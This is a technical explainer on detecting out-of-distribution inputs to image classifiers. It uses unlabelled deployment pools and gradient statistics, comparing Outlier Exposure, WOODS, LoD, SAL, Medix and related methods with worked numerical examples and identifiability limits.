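# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with unlabelled deployment data and gradient statistics

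## The detection problem, the unlabelled pool and the gradient of one input

An image classifier learns to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, but once in use it will receive pictures that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising such inputs so that the system can withhold a prediction. Inputs that follow the distribution of the labelled training data are called in-distribution (ID). OOD detection is related to anomaly detection in statistics, but an input usually counts as OOD because its class is missing from the training labels, not because it is rare.

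*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) describes an object detector trained on BDD-100k, a dataset of road scenes, to recognise cars, pedestrians and other things found on roads. When given a photograph of a helicopter from MS-COCO, a general image dataset, the detector assigned the helicopter one of the labels it was trained on, with high confidence.

Plain image classifiers have the same weakness, partly because their last step, the softmax, turns K raw scores into K probabilities that sum to one. Each probability belongs to a known class, so none is left for "something else". An even spread of probability could still indicate doubt, but ordinary training doesn't teach the classifier to produce one for helicopters, because the training set contains none. The usual remedy is to add a second function that scores every input. The system passes inputs that score at or above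 a threshold to the classifier and rejects the rest.

### Two measures of a detector

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID and 10 OOD test inputs, with higher scores meaning "more ID-like":

| Score | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Here, accepting 19 of the 20 ID inputs puts the threshold at 0.60. Three of the ten OOD inputs score above it, so FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better, and a detector that scores at random gets 95%.

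AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Here, 20 ID inputs and 10 OOD inputs form 200 pairs. Nineteen ID inputs score higher than each of the seven OOD inputs at 0.30, which gives 133 correctly ordered pairs. Ten score higher than each of the two at 0.70, which adds 20, and none scores higher than the one at 0.95. The AUROC is therefore 153/200, or 76.5%, compared with 50% for random scoring.

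A change in one input's score can affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the score of one ID input falls from 0.60 to 0.25, the threshold must drop to 0.25 to keep 19 ID inputs. All ten OOD inputs then pass, and FPR95 rises from 30% to 100%, while AUROC falls only from 76.5% to 73%. With thousands of test images, no single input matters this much, but FPR95 still depends on the lowest-scoring twentieth of the ID data and on little else about the ID scores.

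### Outlier Exposure

The most direct way to teach a detector is to show it things that it should reject. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with curated outliers, an auxiliary training set chosen in advance to contain only OOD inputs. For a classifier f they minimise

E_ID[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E_outliers[H(U; f(x′))].

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on a labelled input x with class y. The second term uses H, the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution U to the classifier's output on an outlier x′, which is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments. After this fine-tuning, the largest softmax probability can serve as the detection score, because the classifier has learned to spread its probability more evenly on unusual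 inputs.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes, using outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large set of images scraped from the web. Detection improved substantially for both classifiers. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100.

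The paper behind those last figures treats OOD as the positive class, which reverses the definition of FPR95 given above. Its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the table of 30 inputs, catching at least 95% of the ten OOD inputs means catching all ten, including the one at 0.95. Every ID input then raises a false alarm, so FPR95 is 100%, compared with 30% under the earlier definition. Work on unlabelled deployment data mostly uses the earlier definition, so its FPR95 figures are not directly comparable with this paper's.

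Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, argue that outliers collected offline may be a poor match for the unknown inputs a model meets in deployment, so the detector may miss those inputs. The experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues partly support this. Using CIFAR-10 as the outlier set for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved on the baseline, and outliers made by adding Gaussian noise to training images did not prepare the network for new kinds of anomaly. Detection also improved when the outliers were more varied. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average area under the precision-recall curve (another summary measure, where higher is better) was 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty.

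In the same paper, however, a house-number classifier exposed to photographs of natural scenes got better at rejecting emojis and letters from street signs, which look nothing like natural scenes. So curated outliers do not have to resemble the OOD inputs that arrive in deployment. A broad set also helps with inputs somewhat unlike the outliers in it, but a narrow set may not, and the developer has to choose the set before seeing the deployment inputs.

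The outlier set also has to be cleaned, because any ID images in it train the classifier to be less confident about its own classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich's code repository for the method, *outlier exposure*, offers a subset of 300,000 web images from which they removed images belonging to the classes of CIFAR and of two scene datasets, Places and LSUN. This is feasible for CIFAR's well-known classes, but for a classifier of rare plant diseases, someone who can recognise the diseases would have to do the sorting.

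### The unlabelled pool

Katz-Samuels and colleagues proposed using the unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier receives, which they call wild data. Collecting these inputs takes almost no effort, and the resulting pool contains the OOD inputs that the system meets. Their detector, WOODS, learns from the pool by constrained optimisation. Two later methods start by using loss gradients to pick likely OOD inputs out of the pool. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAL, and *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method based on medians.

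All three describe the pool with the same formula, the Huber contamination model:

P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out.

P_in is the distribution of ID inputs, P_out is the distribution of OOD inputs, and π, the contamination share, is the fraction of the pool that is OOD. With π = 0.1, a pool of 10,000 images holds about 1,000 OOD images and 9,000 ID images, all unlabelled. At π = 1, the pool would contain only OOD inputs, much like the outlier set that Outlier Exposure needs, except that the developer did not have to guess what to include. The papers do not cover π = 0, where the pool contains no OOD inputs.

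The OOD inputs that a system encounters may change after the pool is collected. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call the setting stationary if the OOD inputs at test time follow the same distribution P_out as those in the pool, and non-stationary otherwise. In the non-stationary case, a pool whose OOD inputs are helicopters may be less useful for detecting horses.

The other is easier to overlook because it is implicit in the notation. Du and colleagues define P_in as the distribution of the labelled training inputs, then use the same symbol in the mixture. The ID part of the pool must therefore match the training data in every respect, including the cameras, the weather and the proportion of pedestrians to cars. If a developer trains on dry-road footage and collects the pool in winter, a car under snow belongs to a known class but does not follow P_in. The formula can only assign it to P_out,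 and a detector that learns from that assignment will reject cars in snow. This kind of change, in which inputs look different while the classes stay the same, is called covariate shift. The formula also treats every pool input as an independent draw with the same π, an assumption that Abbas and colleagues state explicitly in their proofs. Video frames are not independent, because a camera that passes a helicopter can record it in a hundred consecutive frames.

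Simulated pools satisfy the matching assumption almost automatically. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares detection methods on images for plant-disease classification. It trains WOODS on a pool made up of roughly equal parts held-out plant images and general photographs from ImageNet-O. The held-out plant images should resemble the training images about as closely as possible. Photographs that growers take on their phones in a different season and country may not, and users of a plant app are unlikely to send one unrelated photograph for every plant photograph.

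### The gradient of one input

Sorting a pool without labels requires a quantity that can be computed for each input on its own. SAL and Medix use the gradient of the classification loss, a list of numbers describing how the loss would change if each network weight changed slightly. A training step on an input moves the weights against its gradient, so the gradient's length measures how large a correction that input would cause. A trained classifier should need little correction on familiar inputs.

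Computing a loss requires a label, and pool inputs have none, so the class that the classifier predicts serves as a pseudo-label ŷ. The gradient for the network's last layer then has a simple form. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) derived it in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* to choose which unlabelled examples to send to human labellers.

Let h be the feature vector, the output of the second-to-last layer, and let W be the weight matrix of the last layer, with one row W_i for each class. The raw score of class i is z_i = W_i · h, and its softmax probability is p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The cross-entropy loss under the pseudo-label is

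L = −log p_ŷ = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_ŷ.

Differentiate with respect to one score z_i. The first term gives p_i, and the second gives −1 if i is the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. Since z_i depends on the row W_i only through W_i · h, the chain rule multiplies the result by h. The gradient for row i is therefore (p_i − 1)h if i = ŷ, and p_i h for every other class. Stacked into one matrix, the rows give

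∂L/∂W = (p − e_ŷ) hᵀ,

where e_ŷ is the one-hot vector with a 1 at the pseudo-label and zeros elsewhere. The length of such a product is the product of the two lengths, ‖p − e_ŷ‖ · ‖h‖. The first factor depends only on the classifier's output probabilities. Here it is for three outputs of a three-class model:

| Softmax output p | p − e_ŷ | ‖p − e_ŷ‖ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.12 |
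| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (−0.6, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.73 |
| (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | (−0.01, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.012 |

If the feature vectors have equal length, the gradient for the uncertain prediction in the second row is six times as long as the gradient for the ordinary one in the first, and sixty times as long as the gradient for the high-confidence one in the third. The formula does not depend on whether the classifier is right. Suppose the third row is the helicopter, labelled "car" with probability 0.99. Its gradient is almost zero, so by length alone it looks more familiar than a typical car.

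More classes do not change this. The probabilities of the other classes sum to 1 − p_ŷ, so their squares sum to at most (1 − p_ŷ)², and the first factor can never exceed √2 · (1 − p_ŷ). Feature vectors differ in length in practice, but the helicopter's would have to be sixty times as long as the hesitant input's to make up the difference. Earlier layers do not easily avoid the problem either, because backpropagation starts from the same vector p − e_ŷ and multiplies it by terms from the rest of the network.

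The pseudo-label is part of the problem because, as Ash and colleagues prove, the predicted label always gives the shortest last-layer gradient of all K possible labels. If the input in the third row had been labelled with the second class, the first factor would have been 1.40 instead of 0.012, more than a hundred times larger. This property is convenient for active learning, because the length of the pseudo-label gradient is a cautious lower bound on the length of the true-label gradient. An OOD input has no true label among the K classes, so the filter has only the lower bound to use.

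Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, measured last-layer gradient lengths for a classifier of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With pseudo-labels, ID images had shorter gradients than OOD images, as the intuition predicts, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Their method, GradNorm, replaces the one-hot target with the uniform distribution, which turns the first factor into the distance between p and an even spread. ID images then have the longer gradients. GradNorm reached an average FPR95 of 54.70% over four OOD test sets, against 71.03% for the best competing score. On one of the four, the scene collection SUN, its FPR95 was 46.48%. The pseudo-label version was 48.35 points worse, at about 95%, which is what random scoring would get.

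This result is evidence against filtering a pool by pseudo-label gradients, but it isn't conclusive. Huang and colleagues tested each gradient's length by itself, while SAL and Medix also use its direction and compare it with the rest of the pool. Changing to a uniform target doesn't help detect the helicopter either. The Euclidean first factors for the three outputs are then 0.69, 0.08 and 0.80. A longer gradient now indicates a more familiar input, and the helicopter, which the model classifies confidently, has the longest gradient of the three.

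### Medians and singular vectors

A pool yields thousands of gradients, each with one coordinate per weight in the chosen layers, and a filter has to summarise them. Medix uses a median and SAL uses a singular vector, which react to extreme values in nearly opposite ways.

The median of a list of numbers is the middle one after sorting. The numbers −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have a mean and median of 0.1. Replacing the last two with 50 raises the mean to about 20 but leaves the median at 0.1. Replacing a third number with 50 raises the median to 50 as well. The breakdown point of an estimator is the share of bad data below which no choice of bad values can move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, because a single bad value can move the mean by any amount, and one half for the median, which is the highest breakdown point that any sensible estimator of a centre can have.

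A minority of bad numbers can't move the median arbitrarily far, but they can still shift it. If 10% of the numbers are bad and all of them are higher than the good ones, the median of the whole list is at about the 56th percentile of the good numbers. At 40%, it is at about the 83rd. Medix depends on this shift, because it looks for the pool inputs whose removal brings the median gradient back towards the average gradient of the labelled data.

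Gradients are vectors, which have no obvious order for picking a middle one. The element-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. For the vectors (0, 5), (1, 0) and (6, 1), it is (1, 1), which is none of the three. It is quick to compute and as robust as the ordinary median in each coordinate, but it ignores how the coordinates vary together.

The top singular vector captures how the coordinates of the gradients vary together. To find it, we first centre every gradient in the pool by subtracting the reference gradient, which is the average gradient over the labelled ID data. The top singular vector is the direction along which these centred gradients have the largest total squared length. It is the unit vector v that maximises Σ_i ⟨v, g_i⟩², where g_i is the centred gradient of pool input i and ⟨v, g_i⟩ is the signed length of its projection onto v. Because the projections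 are squared, gradients pointing in opposite directions along v both add to the sum. For example, if the centred gradients are (4, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the sum is 16 + 9 = 25 for the horizontal direction and 1 + 1 = 2 for the vertical one, so v is horizontal.

Squaring also gives long gradients much more weight. Consider again the three outputs with equal ‖h‖, ignoring the reference gradient, which is close to zero for a well-fitted classifier. The hesitant input can add up to 0.54 · ‖h‖² to the sum, and the very confident one at most 0.00015 · ‖h‖², a ratio of 3,600 to one. The inputs on which the classifier hesitates therefore largely determine the direction, whether they are OOD or merely difficult ID images. No choice of direction will detect the confident helicopter, because its gradient is short and a vector's projection is never longer than the vector itself.

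## Detectors that use the unlabelled pool without gradients

A gradient filter can miss a helicopter that the classifier labels confidently, because the filter scores the pool using a classifier that is already trained. Other methods train a network on the pool, so the helicopters in it can change the weights. WOODS does this without identifying which pool inputs are OOD.

### WOODS: constraints in place of a filter

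Suppose the developer did have a clean sample of OOD inputs. A sensible goal would be to accept as few of them as possible without rejecting many ID inputs or damaging the classifier. Katz-Samuels and colleagues write this goal as a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise the share of P_out that the detector accepts,
subject to: it rejects at most a share α of P_in, and the classification error is at most τ.

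No clean sample from P_out is available, so the method replaces P_out with P_wild in the first line and leaves the rest unchanged. This looks risky because, with π = 0.1, nine in ten pool inputs are ID, and the objective now rewards the detector for rejecting them too.

The constraint on ID data is what makes it work. Let M be the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses and F the share of ID inputs that it wrongly rejects. The share of the pool that it accepts is

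A = πM + (1 − π)(1 − F).

If F stays at its limit α, the second term is constant, so A can fall only if M falls. In a pool of 10,000 inputs with π = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a detector at the limit accepts 8,550 of the 9,000 ID inputs. A detector that also misses 200 of the 1,000 OOD inputs accepts 8,750 in total, while one that misses only 50 accepts 8,600. The developer can tell that the second is better by counting acceptances, without knowing π or which inputs are OOD. Blanchard, Lee and Scott used the same idea for novelty detection in 2010, and WOODS extends it to a network that must also classify.

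The argument needs F to be at the limit, so Katz-Samuels and colleagues assume that some best detector uses its whole allowance of false rejections. Write M* for that detector's miss rate and A* for the share of the pool it accepts. Rearranging the formula gives

M − M* = (1/π) · [(A − A*) + (1 − π)(F − α)].

The factor 1/π arises from working without labels. At the same F, a detector that accepts one percentage point more of the pool than necessary misses ten percentage points more of the OOD inputs when π = 0.1, and twenty more when π = 0.05.

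The same factor appears in their finite-sample guarantee, which they prove for two-class problems. The guarantee also depends on how flexible the network is, measured by how well it could fit random labels. They concede that deep networks can usually fit random labels very well, in which case the bound is not very informative. They argue that weight decay and a small learning rate limit this flexibility, and conjecture that the classification task itself does too. This is plausible, but the proof still only justifies the objective and doesn't predict how often the trained detector will fail.

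### What the constraints protect

Without the limit α, the detector could reach a perfect score on the pool by rejecting everything. The limit τ is necessary because the detector and the classifier are the same network. WOODS computes its detection score, called the energy, from the classifier's raw scores z_j:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The detector accepts inputs with negative energy and rejects those with positive energy. Training that changed the energies without accounting for the classes could severely reduce the classifier's accuracy.

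Energy carries information that the softmax throws away. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but shifts the energy. Here are two inputs to a three-class model:

| Raw scores | Largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (5, −2, −2) | 0.998 | −5.0 |
| (−2, −9, −9) | 0.998 | 2.0 |

If the first is a car and the second is the helicopter, the classifier assigns both the same confidence, and the factor p − e_ŷ in their gradients is identical. WOODS would still accept the car and reject the helicopter. Training on the pool can therefore, in principle, fix the confident mistake without lowering the classifier's confidence. That depends on whether the network can learn features that distinguish helicopters from cars.

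A count of accepted inputs has no useful gradient, so Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace it with a smooth version. With a learned slope w, taken here as positive, let

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(w · E(x))),

which is near 1 for a clearly accepted input and near 0 for a clearly rejected one. WOODS then minimises the average of s over the pool, while keeping the average of 1 − s over the labelled data below α and the average cross-entropy below τ. The choice of a sigmoid matters. For every input, the acceptance loss s and the rejection loss 1 − s sum to one, just as the real rates do, so the formula for A still holds. The more familiar cross-entropy loss doesn't have this property.

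On CIFAR-100, the protection seems to have worked. Accuracy was 74.79% with WOODS, compared with 75.96% for ordinary training and 71.65% for Outlier Exposure applied to the same kind of pool.

### The augmented Lagrangian method

Gradient descent minimises a single quantity and knows nothing of constraints. The augmented Lagrangian method turns each constraint into a cost and adjusts that cost during training. Let u be the amount by which a constrained loss exceeds its limit. WOODS adds to the pool loss, for each constraint, the term

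ψ(u, λ) = λu + βu²/2 if βu + λ ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise.

Here λ sets the penalty per unit of excess, and β sets how steeply the penalty rises for large excesses. Suppose λ = 0.2, β = 10 and α = 0.05. If the rejection loss on labelled data is 0.15, then u = 0.10, the term equals 0.07, and its slope is 1.2, so training pushes the loss down. Once the loss reaches 0.03, the slope is zero, so reducing the loss further does not lower the term, and the network can reject more of the pool.

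Training repeats three operations:

1. For each step, draw 128 labelled inputs and 128 pool inputs, compute the combined loss and update the network's weights.
2. After each epoch, raise λ for a constraint that the network violates, and lower it for one that it satisfies with room to spare.
3. If a constrained loss exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance, multiply its β by a factor of 1.1 or 1.5.

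Katz-Samuels and colleagues set α and the tolerance to 0.05 each, and τ to twice the loss of the pre-trained classifier. They report that training satisfied the ID constraint to within the tolerance, so the average rejection loss could be as high as 0.10. The procedure also only approximates the textbook method, because it applies the nonlinear penalty to small batches and therefore penalises random variation between them.

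*Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, which trained WOODS for plant images, lists dual variables, penalty weights and constraint tolerances among the extra settings a developer must choose. In the original experiments, Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose settings using known OOD data, which would not be available in a real deployment. Their appendix describes a method that does not need such data. It sets each candidate detector's threshold to reject 5% of held-out ID inputs, then picks the detector that accepts the fewest held-out pool inputs. The formula for A also justifies this choice.

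They also tried a variant, WOODS-alt, that replaces the energy with a small separate network attached to the classifier's features. It did better on OOD inputs like those in the pool, but they expected it to do worse on other kinds, and it did in some of their experiments. Energy detects some OOD inputs before any training on the pool, whereas a new network starts by guessing at random and learns only from the pool.

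### LoD: wrong labels on purpose

In *LoD*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) train a filter using the pool. They argue that labelled ID data dominate the training of most existing filters, so the network tends to treat OOD inputs as ID, and that nobody can choose a filter's threshold well without pure OOD examples. They therefore give every pool input the same new label, K+1, knowing that many of these labels are wrong, and train a classifier with K+1 classes on both the labelled data and the pool.

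The new label, K+1, is right for a helicopter in the pool. No labelled example conflicts with it, so the loss −log p_{K+1} falls towards zero. For a car in the pool, the network is trained to output "K+1" even though it is also trained to output "car" for the labelled cars. The two groups of cars look alike, so the network can't fit both labels and the loss on pool cars stays high.

The size of the compromise follows from the loss. Geng and colleagues average it over the labelled part of each batch and over the pool part separately, then add the two averages. ID inputs therefore pull towards their true classes with weight 1 and towards K+1 with weight 1 − π. If the two sets of ID inputs follow the same distribution, the loss is smallest when the network gives an ID input the new label with probability (1 − π)/(2 − π):

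| π | Probability of K+1 for an ID input | Resulting loss on an ID pool input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.40 |

For OOD inputs that look nothing like the ID data, the ideal loss is zero at every π. So the two groups differ even when OOD inputs are rare, and the developer doesn't need to know π to see the difference.

A flexible network could also memorise the individual cars in the pool. It could then give each of them the label K+1 while still classifying the labelled cars as cars, and the difference in loss would disappear. Research on noisy labels has found that networks tend to fit correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. Geng and colleagues therefore record every pool input's loss throughout training and average it over 100 epochs, so that an input the network memorises late still has a high average from the early epochs. Detection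 kept improving when they trained for up to 500 epochs, so memorisation doesn't seem to have been a problem on those datasets.

Their explanation of this stability is less convincing. Each batch of 128 holds three labelled inputs for every pool input, and they argue that correctly labelled ID inputs dominate training because they outnumber the mislabelled ones. But the loss as written averages the labelled and pool parts separately, so each pool input counts three times as much as each labelled one, which cancels the difference in numbers. More labelled inputs per batch could still help, perhaps because the network then trains on each pool input less often relative to the labelled data and has fewer chances to memorise it. Detection generally improved as the ratio of labelled to pool inputs rose from 1:6 to 6:1.

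The paper's proof has a similar gap. It considers a linear classifier for two Gaussian classes in which every label is wrong with the same probability, below one half. In LoD, the only wrong labels are on known-class inputs labelled K+1. The proof also concerns the difference between the two groups' average losses, and the losses can still overlap a great deal when the averages differ.

The filter's last step is K-means, a standard algorithm that splits data into a chosen number of clusters to minimise the total squared distance to the cluster centres. LoD splits the average losses into two clusters and treats the inputs in the lower one as candidate outliers. Because each input has a single average loss, this is equivalent to setting a threshold halfway between the two centres. The developer no longer sets the threshold, but K-means can put it in the wrong place.

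K-means can mistake difficult ID inputs for outliers when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a pool has 100 inputs: 30 OOD inputs with an average loss of 0 each, 35 easy ID inputs at 1.0 and 35 difficult ID inputs at 0.6. K-means separates the OOD inputs perfectly, because that split has a total squared distance of 2.8, compared with 5.8 for grouping them with the difficult ID inputs. If the pool instead has 2 OOD inputs and 49 of each ID kind, isolating the OOD inputs gives a total squared distance of 3.9, while grouping them with the difficult ID inputs gives only 0.7. K-means then picks the second split, and 49 of the 51 candidate outliers are ID. Geng and colleagues tested contamination shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so their experiments provide little evidence about rarer OOD inputs.

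Having found its candidates, LoD trains a second-stage detector to separate them from the labelled data, as SAL and Medix do.

### Clusters, weights and neighbours

Other methods use structure in the pool while the classifier trains. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) introduced UDG, which clusters the unlabelled data and uses the clusters to separate ID from OOD inputs repeatedly during training. UDG adds the inputs it treats as ID to the classifier's labelled training set and applies Outlier Exposure to the rest. LoD, by contrast, sets aside the pool's ID inputs after filtering.

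A hard decision of this kind can do harm when it is wrong. *C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses weights instead. It combines clustering with Outlier Exposure, gives likely OOD inputs a higher weight than likely ID inputs, and updates the weights during training. The weights have to be very unequal to help much. If 10% of the pool is OOD (π = 0.1), equal weights would put 90% of the pressure towards uniform predictions on ID inputs. Giving each OOD input nine times the weight of an ID input would only make the two groups' total weights equal.

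Because the weights change, the method can correct early mistakes, but it may also reinforce them if a badly weighted input affects the network that sets its next weight. Clustering can fail when known-class inputs in the pool look different from the training data. For example, a car in snow may lie far from the training cars in feature space, so a method that groups by distance could put it with the helicopters.

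STEP (2021) and TSL (2023) also rely on the structure of the feature space, and both address settings with few labelled ID inputs. Roughly, they learn a new representation that keeps neighbouring inputs together while moving the ID and OOD groups apart. They can then use information from an unlabelled input's neighbours, which helps when there are too few labels to train a good classifier.

### Joint training or filtering

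LoD belongs with the explicit filters, although Abbas and colleagues list it among methods that lack a clear mechanism for finding outliers. WOODS trains everything jointly and never produces a list of candidates, and C-WOE's use of weights is close to this approach. UDG falls between these two groups because it makes definite assignments but keeps revising them.

A list has practical advantages. Someone can look through the candidate outliers, notice that half of them are cars in snow, and stop before training a detector on them. WOODS offers nothing to inspect. Its constraint doesn't protect those cars either, because the labelled data contain no snow, and rejecting them improves its score on the pool. (SCONE, a later extension of WOODS, allows for such inputs explicitly.)

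A detector trained on a fixed list inherits the list's mistakes. Abbas and colleagues replaced Medix's filter with a crude one that flags pool inputs with low softmax confidence, leaving the second stage unchanged. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, FPR95 was 35.43% with the crude filter, against 0.16% for Medix and 0.17% for WOODS, which uses no filter. Even a good filter doesn't always help, since WOODS did slightly better than Medix in their ImageNet test with texture photographs as OOD inputs. Another argument against filtering, which applies to both WOODS and LoD's (K+1)-class network, is that training a detector to separate ID data from the whole pool can be enough.

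WOODS depends on π through the factor 1/π, and LoD depends on it through the position of the K-means threshold, although neither method takes π as an input.

Abbas and colleagues also object that WOODS and SAL assume a set ratio of ID to OOD inputs in each training batch, which a large, randomly mixed pool would not provide. This is mistaken for WOODS. Its objective contains no such ratio, and in the experiments Katz-Samuels and colleagues drew each pool input from the OOD data independently with probability π. With π = 0.1, a batch of 128 pool inputs holds about 13 OOD inputs on average, but usually anywhere from 6 to 20. WOODS does fix the number of labelled and pool inputs per batch, as does LoD, but a developer can do that without knowing which pool inputs are OOD. SAL's definition doesn't assume a set ratio per batch either, since its singular vector comes from a sum over the whole pool.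 Abbas and colleagues may have meant the simulations, which can mix ID and OOD inputs batch by batch, but shuffling a large real pool would have nearly the same effect.

A pool with no OOD inputs (π = 0) is a harder case, and a developer who has just collected an unlabelled pool can't rule it out. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set it aside as straightforward because nothing novel occurs. The formula for A then reduces to 1 − F, so WOODS gains by rejecting as many ID inputs as the constraint permits. If the constraint also holds on new data, WOODS wrongly rejects at most about 5% of ID inputs, or somewhat more given the tolerance. But if the network has memorised which images came from the pool, it can satisfy the constraint on the labelled training images and still reject far more of the new ones. LoD has no such limit, even in principle. K-means returns two clusters whatever it receives, so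 LoD would label part of an all-ID pool as OOD and train its detector to reject similar inputs.

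## What cannot be learned from a contaminated pool

SAL and Medix filter the pool before they train a detector. With unlimited data they could skip that step, because a classifier trained to tell the labelled ID data from the whole pool would already rank inputs correctly. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, derive this from the mixture formula. Dividing the pool's density by the ID density gives

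p_wild(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x) / p_in(x).

An ideal detector would set a threshold on the ratio p_out/p_in, which by the Neyman–Pearson lemma misses the fewest OOD inputs for any given share of rejected ID inputs. Estimating this ratio directly requires a sample from P_out, but the developer can estimate the left side from just the pool and the labelled data. For any π above zero, the left side rises exactly when p_out/p_in rises, so both rank inputs in the same order and the developer doesn't need to know π.

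Here is what a perfect classifier of pool against ID data would output, if it gave the two groups equal weight:

| p_out/p_in | Probability of "pool", π = 0.1 | Probability of "pool", π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.474 | 0.497 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.655 | 0.522 |
| 100 | 0.916 | 0.666 |

The order is right in both columns, but at π = 0.01, an input ten times as likely under P_out as under P_in scores only 0.025 above one that is never OOD. A network trained on a few thousand images can easily make larger errors.

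Blanchard and colleagues saw this effect on small benchmark datasets. On a dataset of heart patients, where the pool held at most 50 records, the pool-based detector's AUROC was 85.4% when half the pool was novel and 59.3% when a tenth was. A detector that ignored the pool and rejected inputs in regions of low ID density scored 79.3%. This simpler method is optimal only if novel inputs are spread evenly over the region that ID inputs occupy, and it can fail badly otherwise. On the splice dataset it scored 41.5%, worse than guessing, while the pool-based detector scored 63.0% with a tenth of the pool novel.

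### What a filter adds and removes

A filter can strengthen a weak contrast. Suppose it flags 80% of the OOD inputs and 5% of the ID inputs. From a pool of 10,000 with π = 0.1, it selects 800 OOD and 450 ID inputs, so the OOD share rises from 10% to 64%.

The cost shows up in the density ratio. Let s(x) be the probability that the filter selects input x. The density of the candidate outliers, divided by the ID density, is then proportional to

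s(x) · [(1 − π) + π · p_out(x) / p_in(x)].

The second-stage detector learns this product. A gradient filter almost never selects the helicopter that the classifier confidently labels "car", so its product is close to zero. With unlimited data, the second-stage detector would accept the helicopter along with the easiest cars, whereas a classifier trained on the unfiltered pool would reject it. A real network might still learn to reject it by training on other helicopters that the filter did catch, but the argument doesn't guarantee this. The case for filtering therefore depends on data being limited, and it weakens as the pool grows.

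The density argument also requires the pool's ID inputs to have the same distribution as the labelled data. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) explains that research on learning from positive and unlabelled examples calls this the "selected completely at random" assumption. Suppose snow-covered cars are twenty times as common among the pool's ID inputs as in the training data. With π = 0.1, their pool-to-ID ratio is at least 0.9 · 20 = 18. An OOD input in the last row of the table has a ratio of only 10.9, so the detector would reject the snow-covered cars first. Collecting more winter data would reinforce this error.

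### Why the pool does not reveal π

Consider a classifier of plant diseases and a new virus that infects plants at random. In one region, 20% of the photographs show infected plants, all with visible symptoms. In another, 40% show infected plants, but half of those have no symptoms yet and look exactly like the ordinary photographs. Writing Q for the distribution of photographs with symptoms, the second pool is

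0.6 P_in + 0.4 (0.5 P_in + 0.5 Q) = 0.8 P_in + 0.2 Q,

which is also the first pool. No algorithm can tell π = 0.2 from π = 0.4 here, however many photographs it receives.

The ideal ranking is the same in both regions, but the error rates differ. A detector that rejects every plant with symptoms and 5% of the plants that look ordinary accepts 76% of the pool in either region. It misses no infected plants in the first region but 47.5% of them in the second. A developer can therefore train the best possible detector from a pool and still not know its outlier error, the share of OOD inputs that it misses.

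Blanchard and colleagues restore a unique answer by assuming that P_out is a "proper novelty distribution", which later work calls irreducibility. This means that P_out cannot be a mixture that contains some share of P_in. The symptomless infections violate this condition, but it still allows a good deal of overlap between P_in and P_out. If the new virus produced leaves identical to those of one known disease, P_out would remain irreducible as long as the virus never produced leaves like those of the other known diseases, because any share of P_in would include all of them.

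Under irreducibility, some kinds of ID input are almost never OOD, so the pool-to-ID ratio falls to 1 − π at its lowest, and π can be read off from there. Any detector also gives a lower bound. If it accepts a share A of the pool and wrongly rejects a share F of ID inputs, then

π ≥ 1 − A / (1 − F).

For the plant detector, this gives 1 − 0.76/0.95 = 0.2, which is correct for the first region and too low for the second. With 10,000 fresh inputs from each source, allowing for sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality at 95% for each sample) lowers the bound to about 0.17. If only 1% of the pool were OOD, the same calculation would give a negative number even for a detector that caught all hundred OOD inputs.

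Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can give a useful upper bound on the proportion of OOD inputs in a pool that holds for every pair of distributions, even if P_out is irreducible, because OOD inputs can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from ID inputs. The proof excludes finite sets of possible inputs, but the set of possible digital images, though finite, is far too large for this exception to help. A developer can thus collect evidence that a pool contains OOD inputs, but can never establish from the pool that it contains none.

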